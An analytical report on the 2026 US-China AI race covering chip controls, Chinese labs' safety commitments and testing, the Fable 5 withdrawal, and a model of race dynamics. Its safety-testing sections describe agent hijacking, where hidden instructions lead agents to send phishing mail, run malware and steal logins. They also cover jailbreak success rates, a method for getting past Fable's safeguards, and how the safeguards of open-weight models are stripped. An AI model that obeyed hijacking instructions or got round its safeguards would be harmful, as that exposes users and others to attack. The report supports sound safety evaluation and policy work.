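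Even if the documents are accurate, the deal came after K3's launch, so it cannot explain how Moonshot trained the model. With the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, enough for experiments or serving some customers but far too few to train a model like K3. Moonshot would pay 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), about four and a half times the American rate, which it would have no reason to do if Chinese companies could easily get these chips.

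A large share of the chips in China may have been smuggled in. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, excluding chips outside the country. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, though these records don't prove it.

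One new case can change such estimates a great deal. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

Given these estimates, Amodei was probably too confident in doubting that a country could hide $10 billion of chip smuggling. At $20,000 a chip, the price his own figures imply, 660,000 chips would cost about $13 billion, though the real sum may be lower because newer chips offer more computing power per dollar. His view that smuggling could not match the largest American purchases is better supported, since OpenAI alone was using more than twice Epoch AI's middle estimate for everything smuggled into China.

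### What would have happened without the controls

A good Chinese model shows that the controls have failed only if the lab could not have done better with more chips, though people often draw that conclusion from the model's release alone. K3 might have come out months earlier, or matched Fable 5, if Moonshot had been free to buy all the chips it could afford. The fact that K3 trailed Fable 5 is equally weak evidence that the controls worked. Chinese labs would probably have trailed anyway, since their American rivals started earlier and spend far more.

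Amodei's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fourfold each year allows a rough calculation. If computing power were all that mattered, a lab with *R* times less of it would reach each level later by

delay in years = log *R* / log 4.

A lab with a quarter of a rival's computing power would be one year behind. OpenAI's computing budget is about 18 times DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek would be about two years behind. If only half of OpenAI's budget went to research and all of DeepSeek's did, the gap would still be about 19 months. But the measured gap for models released in mid-2026 is four to seven months.

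The Chinese labs must therefore be making up for much of the shortage in other ways, or computing power matters less than the formula implies. They can skip many experiments because American releases show which methods work, and they can train on American models' answers. Their own engineering also helps. A lab that already does well with few chips might still gain a great deal from having more.

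In an article that argues for keeping the controls, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The chips would also roughly double China's current total computing power, as estimated by ChinaTalk. But Beijing has also limited purchases of American chips, so some of the three million might never have arrived even if Washington had allowed the sale.

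The effect on Huawei is also uncertain. Without any controls, it would have had more competition from Nvidia at home, but also access to foreign memory and better factories. Nvidia's argument that the controls strengthen Huawei rests only on the lost competition. Epoch AI's production estimates suggest that the limits on manufacturing have so far mattered more.

The coming year may help separate the effect of the chip rules from that of the distillation defences, because the two labs in the Reuters report depend on foreign chips to different degrees. Moonshot rents foreign chips for training. Zhipu has its own centre with Chinese chips, though the forecast for GLM-5.5 suggests the lab still needs some from abroad. The loss of chips is the more likely cause if Moonshot falls much further behind than Zhipu, while the distillation defences are the better explanation if both slow down about equally.

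## Safety promises and safety tests of the three labs

Zhipu is the only one of the three labs known to have signed an international promise to publish a plan for severe risks. The plan was due in February 2025, but Zhipu had not published one by June 2026. DeepSeek and Zhipu signed a looser set of commitments in China. Moonshot was not among the first signatories of either document. Chinese law requires safety tests before a chatbot reaches the public. These tests mostly check for political and other forbidden content, so most of the evidence on dangerous uses such as hacking comes from American and British government testers.

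### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, although the organisers had approached others, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company has to:

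1. Assess the risks of its most capable models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable, and explain how it chose them.
3. Describe how it will keep each risk below its threshold.
4. State in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If the company cannot bring the risk back down, it must not develop or release the model.

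A company might decide, for example, never to release a model that gave an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous virus. It would then have to test new models for that ability and explain what it would do if one came close to having it.

Signatories promised to set all this out in a public safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks only its reputation.

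Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, that it had not published an official framework "yet". Its answer came in a questionnaire for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Other companies have missed the deadline too. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. By June 2026, the French company Mistral had no framework either, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published theirs.

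Zhipu said in the questionnaire that it had more than ten technical staff working on product safety, including filters and defences against misuse. It said it could return all users to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours, and had held an emergency drill in the past year. It also claimed to have an internal plan for keeping AGI under control. It said it had not published the plan because the field was changing fast and much was still uncertain. That is a weak excuse, since the Seoul commitments expressly let companies revise their approach as the science develops.

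Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No leader of the other eight companies in the index had signed. The signature does not bind Zhipu, and a ban on superintelligence would not necessarily stop the company from building AGI.

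### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories include Zhipu and DeepSeek, which an English translation calls "DeepQuest", but not Moonshot.

The signatories promised to put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety. They also promised to have experts attack each model to find weaknesses, known as red-teaming, before releasing or updating it. They agreed to tell the public about a model's limits and risks, and to take "appropriate safety measures" when they release open-source models. The Seoul commitments do not specifically address open-source releases.

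Singer found some wording identical to that of the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese document has no thresholds and no promise to hold back a model that crosses one. For large models, it prioritizes testing general reasoning and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A lab could probably satisfy it without measuring whether its model helps people make weapons. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for the AI industry.

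The commitments may still matter more than a purely private pledge would. China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and Singer notes that recommendations its working groups made in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In July 2025 a network of Chinese research institutions issued an expanded version of the commitments, adding a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek signed it. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that the company was missing from this second round. A reader replied under their article that the companies had not yet had anything new to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they were carrying out the original commitments. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek under the expanded version.

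DeepSeek described R1's safety in its paper on the model, published in *Nature* in September 2025. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that adding its own filters made R1 safer. It also acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions and that further training by others could undo the model's protections. The assessment covered only R1 and set no thresholds for later models.

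| Lab | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Public safety framework by 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | None |
| Moonshot | Not an original signatory | Not among the first signatories | Not assessed in the index |
| Zhipu | Signed | Signed | None, although due in February 2025 |

Zhipu came closer to what it had promised in Seoul when it released GLM-5.4 in late 2026, because it made API access conditional on a safety assessment. But unless Zhipu publishes its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

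### What Chinese law tests for

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* likens China's filing process for public chatbots, which includes a security assessment, to licensing, and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* counts 988 filed services by 30 June 2026.

The current standard for the assessment is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It followed the 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in which TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, names more than 30 risks. Some, such as discrimination and leaks of personal data, concern regulators in most countries, while others are specific to China, including how a model should answer questions about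 the country's political system and history.

Almost all the risks on the 2024 list are about what a model says. *Basic Safety Requirements* classes 29 of them as types of illegal or harmful content. It also tells companies to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, under the current standard a company puts 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of 300 questions it is not supposed to answer. Reviewers check 4,000 samples of the training data by hand. The standard is officially a recommendation, but it becomes binding in practice when regulators use it to decide on a filing.

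A pass mark based on an average suits common, minor failures better than rare, catastrophic ones. A model can answer up to 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass, so if ten of the 300 were about making weapons, it could answer all ten and pass.

Regulators could add tests of dangerous abilities without changing the law. A commentary in Compliance Week argues that they would need only new standards on what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file. TC260 took a step in this direction in September 2025, when it added loss of control over AI to the risks in its governance framework, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. But the framework is guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding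 rules. In July 2026 China introduced three sets of rules, on AI ethics, agents and human-like chatbots. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees them as a move from broad principles to more detailed requirements.

### Political content in the models' answers

Chinese models follow the Chinese government's official line more often than American ones do. In September 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

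Three months later, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of the Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to that of R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, and 7% in English. The model showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

Moonshot may have trained K2 Thinking mainly for the questions a Chinese regulator would ask. The difference between its Chinese and English answers could also come from the training data, because censors have removed much criticism of the Party from Chinese websites. Either way, a foreign company that tests a Chinese model only in English could miss most of the censorship its Chinese-speaking users would meet.

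### Hijacking and jailbreaks

Poor safeguards can also harm the person using a model. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read while doing its job. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email might forward their passwords after reading instructions to do so in a message.

In 2025, CAISI tested whether agents built on DeepSeek's models would follow malicious instructions. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents using leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details, all in a simulated environment. The ratio does not show how often either group failed, since it would be the same for failure rates of 12% and 1% as for 60% and 5%.

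A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI built a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid attacks in each. It chose from 31 publicly known attacks and set four malicious goals for them. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, it ran the real test with the attack that had worked best in trial runs. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

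CAISI then had an automated system develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place, with five runs.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, first in plain words and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions, so they do not measure how much Chinese models have improved, but they show that an open-weight Chinese model can be harder to manipulate than R1-0528 was.

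### Hacking tasks and biology questions

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on whether a request looked malicious. CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. These tasks did not state a harmful purpose, and security researchers do similar work to prove that a flaw is serious, so refusing every such request would also block legitimate users. Ten tasks is also a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks on average would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

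In a joint test that month, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. The American models ran without some of their usual safeguards, so the test cannot show how often their commercial versions would have refused.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI graded whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A detailed answer full of mistakes would therefore count against a model's safeguards even though it might be useless to an attacker. The result is better evidence of weak refusals than of how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

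The comparison of safeguards also depends on how people run the models. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters, as a company hosting them itself might. CAISI acknowledged that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Zhipu's own service, which it did not test.

### Tests by Chinese institutions

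Chinese researchers have begun to test for the severe risks that the filing process mostly leaves out. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing these risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues note that the Shanghai lab used testing software from UK AISI and chose risks and methods close to those used in British and American practice.

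The framework has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. In the tests, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. The results predate every Chinese model that CAISI tested in 2026, and open-weight models have become much better at hacking since these tests.

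Concordia AI has counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, so China has enough people who can test a lab's models. It also has a counterpart to the British and American testing bodies, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025. But in October of that year the association had no dedicated staff or budget, and Elmgren and colleagues described it as mainly a way for China to take part in international discussions. No known Chinese rule requires a model to pass tests for severe risks before it is released.

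### Why users can remove an open model's safeguards

A closed model usually has two kinds of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and separate programs on the company's servers check what goes in and comes out. People who download an open-weight model do not have to run those programs, and they can alter the model until it stops refusing. The developer cannot recall the copies, suspend the users or see what they do. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

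A developer can prepare for this by making its own model as dangerous as it can before release and measuring the result. OpenAI did so for biology and hacking with its open-weight model gpt-oss and published the findings. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested its latest model this way only for deception and autonomy. That leaves out biology and hacking, where CAISI later found gaps in GLM-5.2's safeguards.

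Defenders of open release generally accept that people can remove the safeguards, but dispute how much extra harm this causes. They compare what a criminal could do with an open model to what the same person could already do with a search engine, a textbook or a jailbroken closed model. They also argue that outside researchers can find and repair flaws in an open model, that hospitals and banks can run one without sending their data to a supplier, and that open weights stop a few companies from controlling the technology. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

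The comparison with a search engine was more convincing when open models were weak. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches a leading American model from June 2026 in some simulated network attacks, and no search engine can carry out an attack by itself. A jailbroken closed model is a closer comparison, but its developer can still close the account or fix the weakness. Defenders can use K3.1 Pro too, so whether its release does more harm than good depends partly on whether they find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, which CAISI's tests do not measure.

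### Comparison with the American labs

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies from A to F and averaged their grades. It did not grade Moonshot. The table leaves out Alibaba, which got a D−, and Mistral, which got an F.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | D− | F |
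| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− | F | F |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D | D− | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | D | D− |

Zhipu and DeepSeek both received a D in the previous edition. The experts wrote that these grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety efforts. They described leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance as "complete passivity".

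The grades depend heavily on what a company publishes, so a lab that tested carefully in private would get a low grade, and a lab with a good framework could get a high one even if its model were dangerous. Still, the difference in published testing is large. The institute found no published tests of whether DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5 could automate AI research or scheme against the people supervising it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published work on both subjects.

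The American tests also have weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 was below its threshold for automating AI research partly because one of its officers judged that the model could not replace senior researchers. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their safety tests only after its model was in wide use inside the company. xAI published no tests on automating AI research. It scored below Zhipu overall, and Meta scored below Zhipu on current harms.

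The American companies received better grades, but OpenAI and Google face lawsuits from families who say the companies' chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves before they died by suicide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the companies that published the frameworks they promised, have since weakened earlier commitments to pause development.

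## How the rivalry affects safety rules in both countries

American companies have loosened some safety promises with their rivals in mind, which fits the usual fear that an AI race will lead each side to cut safety work to stay ahead. But in June 2026, Washington forced one of the best American models off the market because it feared foreign misuse. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to talk about AI and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they have not agreed to anything that would slow either country's labs.

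### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

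A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best given what the others choose, which depends on what it knows:

- **It knows nobody's capability, including its own:** *s* = μ / (*en*)
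- **It knows only its own capability, *x*:** *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1)
- **It knows everyone's capability:** the leader chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team

If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

Suppose two labs with *e* = 1 know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other lab could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would rather have a 20% chance of success than let its rival win. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the other lab could not win even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could afford to be completely safe.

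The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same with less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| The same with five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| The same with capability mattering less (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

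Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks. In this model, the teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Which of the other two cases is safer can vary. When enmity and μ are both low, the teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own.

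### How well the model fits these labs

The competition between American and Chinese labs is closest to the case where everyone's capability is known. Benchmarks, government tests and downloadable weights show roughly where each side stands, although American labs keep their newest models private. If the model of the race is right, a report that Chinese labs are only weeks behind is itself dangerous, because American labs may conclude that their lead is too small to give them time for safety work. Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead relies on the same reasoning.

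Other assumptions of the race model fit the actual competition less well. It assumes a single finish line, whereas Moonshot and Anthropic can both sell models and release better ones a few months later. It also treats each lab's capabilities as independent of the others'. If Chinese labs learn partly from American models, an American lab that slows down may slow its pursuers too, and so lose less of its lead than the model predicts. And safety work does not always slow a lab down, since some of it, such as making an agent follow instructions, also makes the product more useful to customers.

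The assumption that a disaster is equally bad for everyone fits the risk of losing control of AI, but it fits cyberattacks less well, because they can harm one country while benefiting another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who discussed the paper with Armstrong and colleagues, now denies that the United States and China are in such a race.

The model also leaves out governments, which can punish a company for releasing a model too early or stop it from doing so.

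### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave selected organisations access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government used export control powers to order the company to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its staff. The order came from the Commerce Department, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

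The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that foreign adversaries could use such methods in attacks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

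Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed nothing special about the model. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order took Fable away from its customers, while attackers could still get the same help elsewhere, including from a Chinese lab. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. They do not show that K2.7 was as dangerous as Fable would be with no safeguards.

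On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to help them test the safeguards before release.

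In this case, concern about foreign adversaries made the American government stricter. But the order was an unusual safety measure because, on its face, it let any American keep using a model that officials thought was unsafe in foreign hands. It also put Fable at a competitive disadvantage, since Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable was unavailable.

The dates are also relevant to the charge that Moonshot distilled Fable. Before K3 launched on 16 July, the public could use Fable for about three days in June and 15 in July. Unless Moonshot had some other access, it had about 18 days to collect Fable's answers, rather than the full five weeks between the two launches.

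### Whether the government should approve models

When the controls ended, the government still had no settled procedure for checking new models. OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June gave officials until August to create standard tests for security risks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called this an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

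Anthropic wanted a more permanent arrangement, and in June it proposed a law that would let the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. After the Fable episode, the company again asked for binding rules that applied equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would restrain Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, and would make a sudden order like the one in June less likely.

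Sacks cited K3 against this proposal within a day of the model's launch, as part of his general case against regulation. His argument is partly sound because an American agency cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights, as Axios noted. Blocking an American model achieves little if a Chinese model with the same dangerous ability is already available.

Sacks's claim that approval would make America lose its lead is weaker. The Fable order kept the model off the market for 18 days, and the best estimates put Chinese labs four to seven months behind in mid-2026. A similar delay to every release would reduce that lead by about 10% to 15%, or less if officials ran their tests alongside the company's own. A slow agency could reduce it much more. But the delays would not add up from one model to the next unless they also slowed research, and a lab can normally keep working with a model it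 has not released.

### What company policies say about rivals

Some companies' safety policies allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. The table compares three versions.

| Policy | When it applies | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements |
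| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Another developer reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | No particular event needed | Keep training where earlier versions required a pause |

Under its own conditions, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Anthropic's 2024 version required the company to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

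The reasoning behind these clauses is that once one dangerous system is available, a second adds little risk. This is partly true, since an attacker needs only one capable model. It is less convincing for loss of control, because each poorly supervised system could fail in its own way. The clauses also let one careless company lower the standard for several others, a process Armstrong and colleagues describe.

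Anthropic's 2026 revision went further by separating what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and by dropping the promise to stop training whenever its safeguards could not keep up. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises by one company made little sense while competitors sped ahead. According to Time, Anthropic would still delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company that knows a rival is close would therefore have less reason to wait, as in the model.

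Neither company cited Chinese labs as the reason for its clause. OpenAI published its version three months after R1 came out, but the wording covers any frontier developer, including Meta and xAI. Anthropic gave three reasons for its 2026 changes: dangerous abilities were hard to measure, the political climate favoured competitiveness, and some necessary safeguards were beyond what any company could provide alone. Only the political climate is plausibly connected to China, through politicians' arguments about the country.

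Chinese releases could still trigger OpenAI's clause. Kimi K3.1 Pro might do so because of its hacking capabilities, but OpenAI would have to show that its own less restricted model did not add meaningfully to the harm.

### Companies that held back

The leading American companies have sometimes accepted delays despite the competition. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the general public for two months after it first gave outsiders access in April. Before launching Fable, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and it set the filters to block many harmless requests. The filters made the product more annoying to use, which suggests that Anthropic cared about more than staying ahead of K3.

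On 28 July, 12 days after K3's launch, employees of the leading American labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary, but did not promise to slow down themselves. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Both statements appear in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

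The reaction to Anthropic's slowdown plan shows how easily people use China as an argument against caution. Leavy (2026) made that argument in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Trump told reporters that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins." In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suspected a commercial motive for the plan, because investors may not like a company that has to keep spending billions on ever-larger models.

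Outsiders cannot easily tell how much either company slowed down. Both released flagship models in November, so neither stopped, but only the companies know when those models would otherwise have appeared. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay, whose proposals for legislation include audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A law would be easier to check than a voluntary slowdown, but an American law would not solve the problem of China.

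### Rules and open release in China

China's regulators have loosened and tightened their AI rules at different times. In April 2023, when Chinese companies were hurrying to answer ChatGPT, the internet regulator proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final rules, issued that July, asked them only to take effective steps to improve the data. They also exempted research that a company kept from the public, and gave development and security equal weight. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a comprehensive AI law, but the 2025 plan did not.

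China introduced more detailed rules as its models improved, including the 2025 testing standard for chatbots and the three sets of rules from July 2026. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2025 that Beijing tends to tighten control over AI when it feels confident about its technology and economy, and to relax it when it feels vulnerable. If they are right, American pressure could make Chinese rules looser, while a smaller technology gap with the US could make them stricter. The timing of the rules fits this argument, but regulators also had domestic reasons for many of them, such as preventing fraud and controlling political speech.

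Neither phase has stopped the labs from publishing their models' weights. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks, though the two models may differ on other kinds of attack. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations because of its hacking ability.

Releasing models openly suits the labs commercially, and competition with the United States gives the government a diplomatic reason to allow it. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). There is no clear evidence that Beijing has considered a severe risk from an open model and accepted it in order to compete. It may not have a procedure for making that decision.

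### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents had met three times by the end of November, and a fourth meeting was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Discussion of "guardrails" and a decision to start talks between the governments |
| Washington, 24–25 September | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and a dialogue due to meet by November |
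| Shenzhen, 19 November | Agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Accounts of the Beijing meeting differ. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models. According to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026), Trump said only that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked which ones, he answered "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", which suggests that the two sides had not settled what the guardrails would be. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* still thought the plan to build new institutions was among the summit's most important and least noticed results.

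In September the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, so that officials would know whom to contact if, for example, an AI agent from one country caused damage in the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as short on details and reported no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the planned talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's usual term for AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue met by its November deadline.

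The Shenzhen agreement is known mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also spoke of humans being involved in "any" military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule covering only major actions would still let a drone choose its own targets in a minor clash. Neither wording specifies what a person has to do to be involved, or how one army could check that another was complying.

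Trump and Xi moved no closer on regulating AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against rules that could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Xi's position is easy to hold in general terms, and he did not offer to limit what Chinese labs may train or publish.

### What scientists' talks have achieved

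Researchers from both countries were discussing these risks well before their presidents did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, have brought together Western scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao. Participants at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing proposed red lines that no AI should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to make such limits verifiable.

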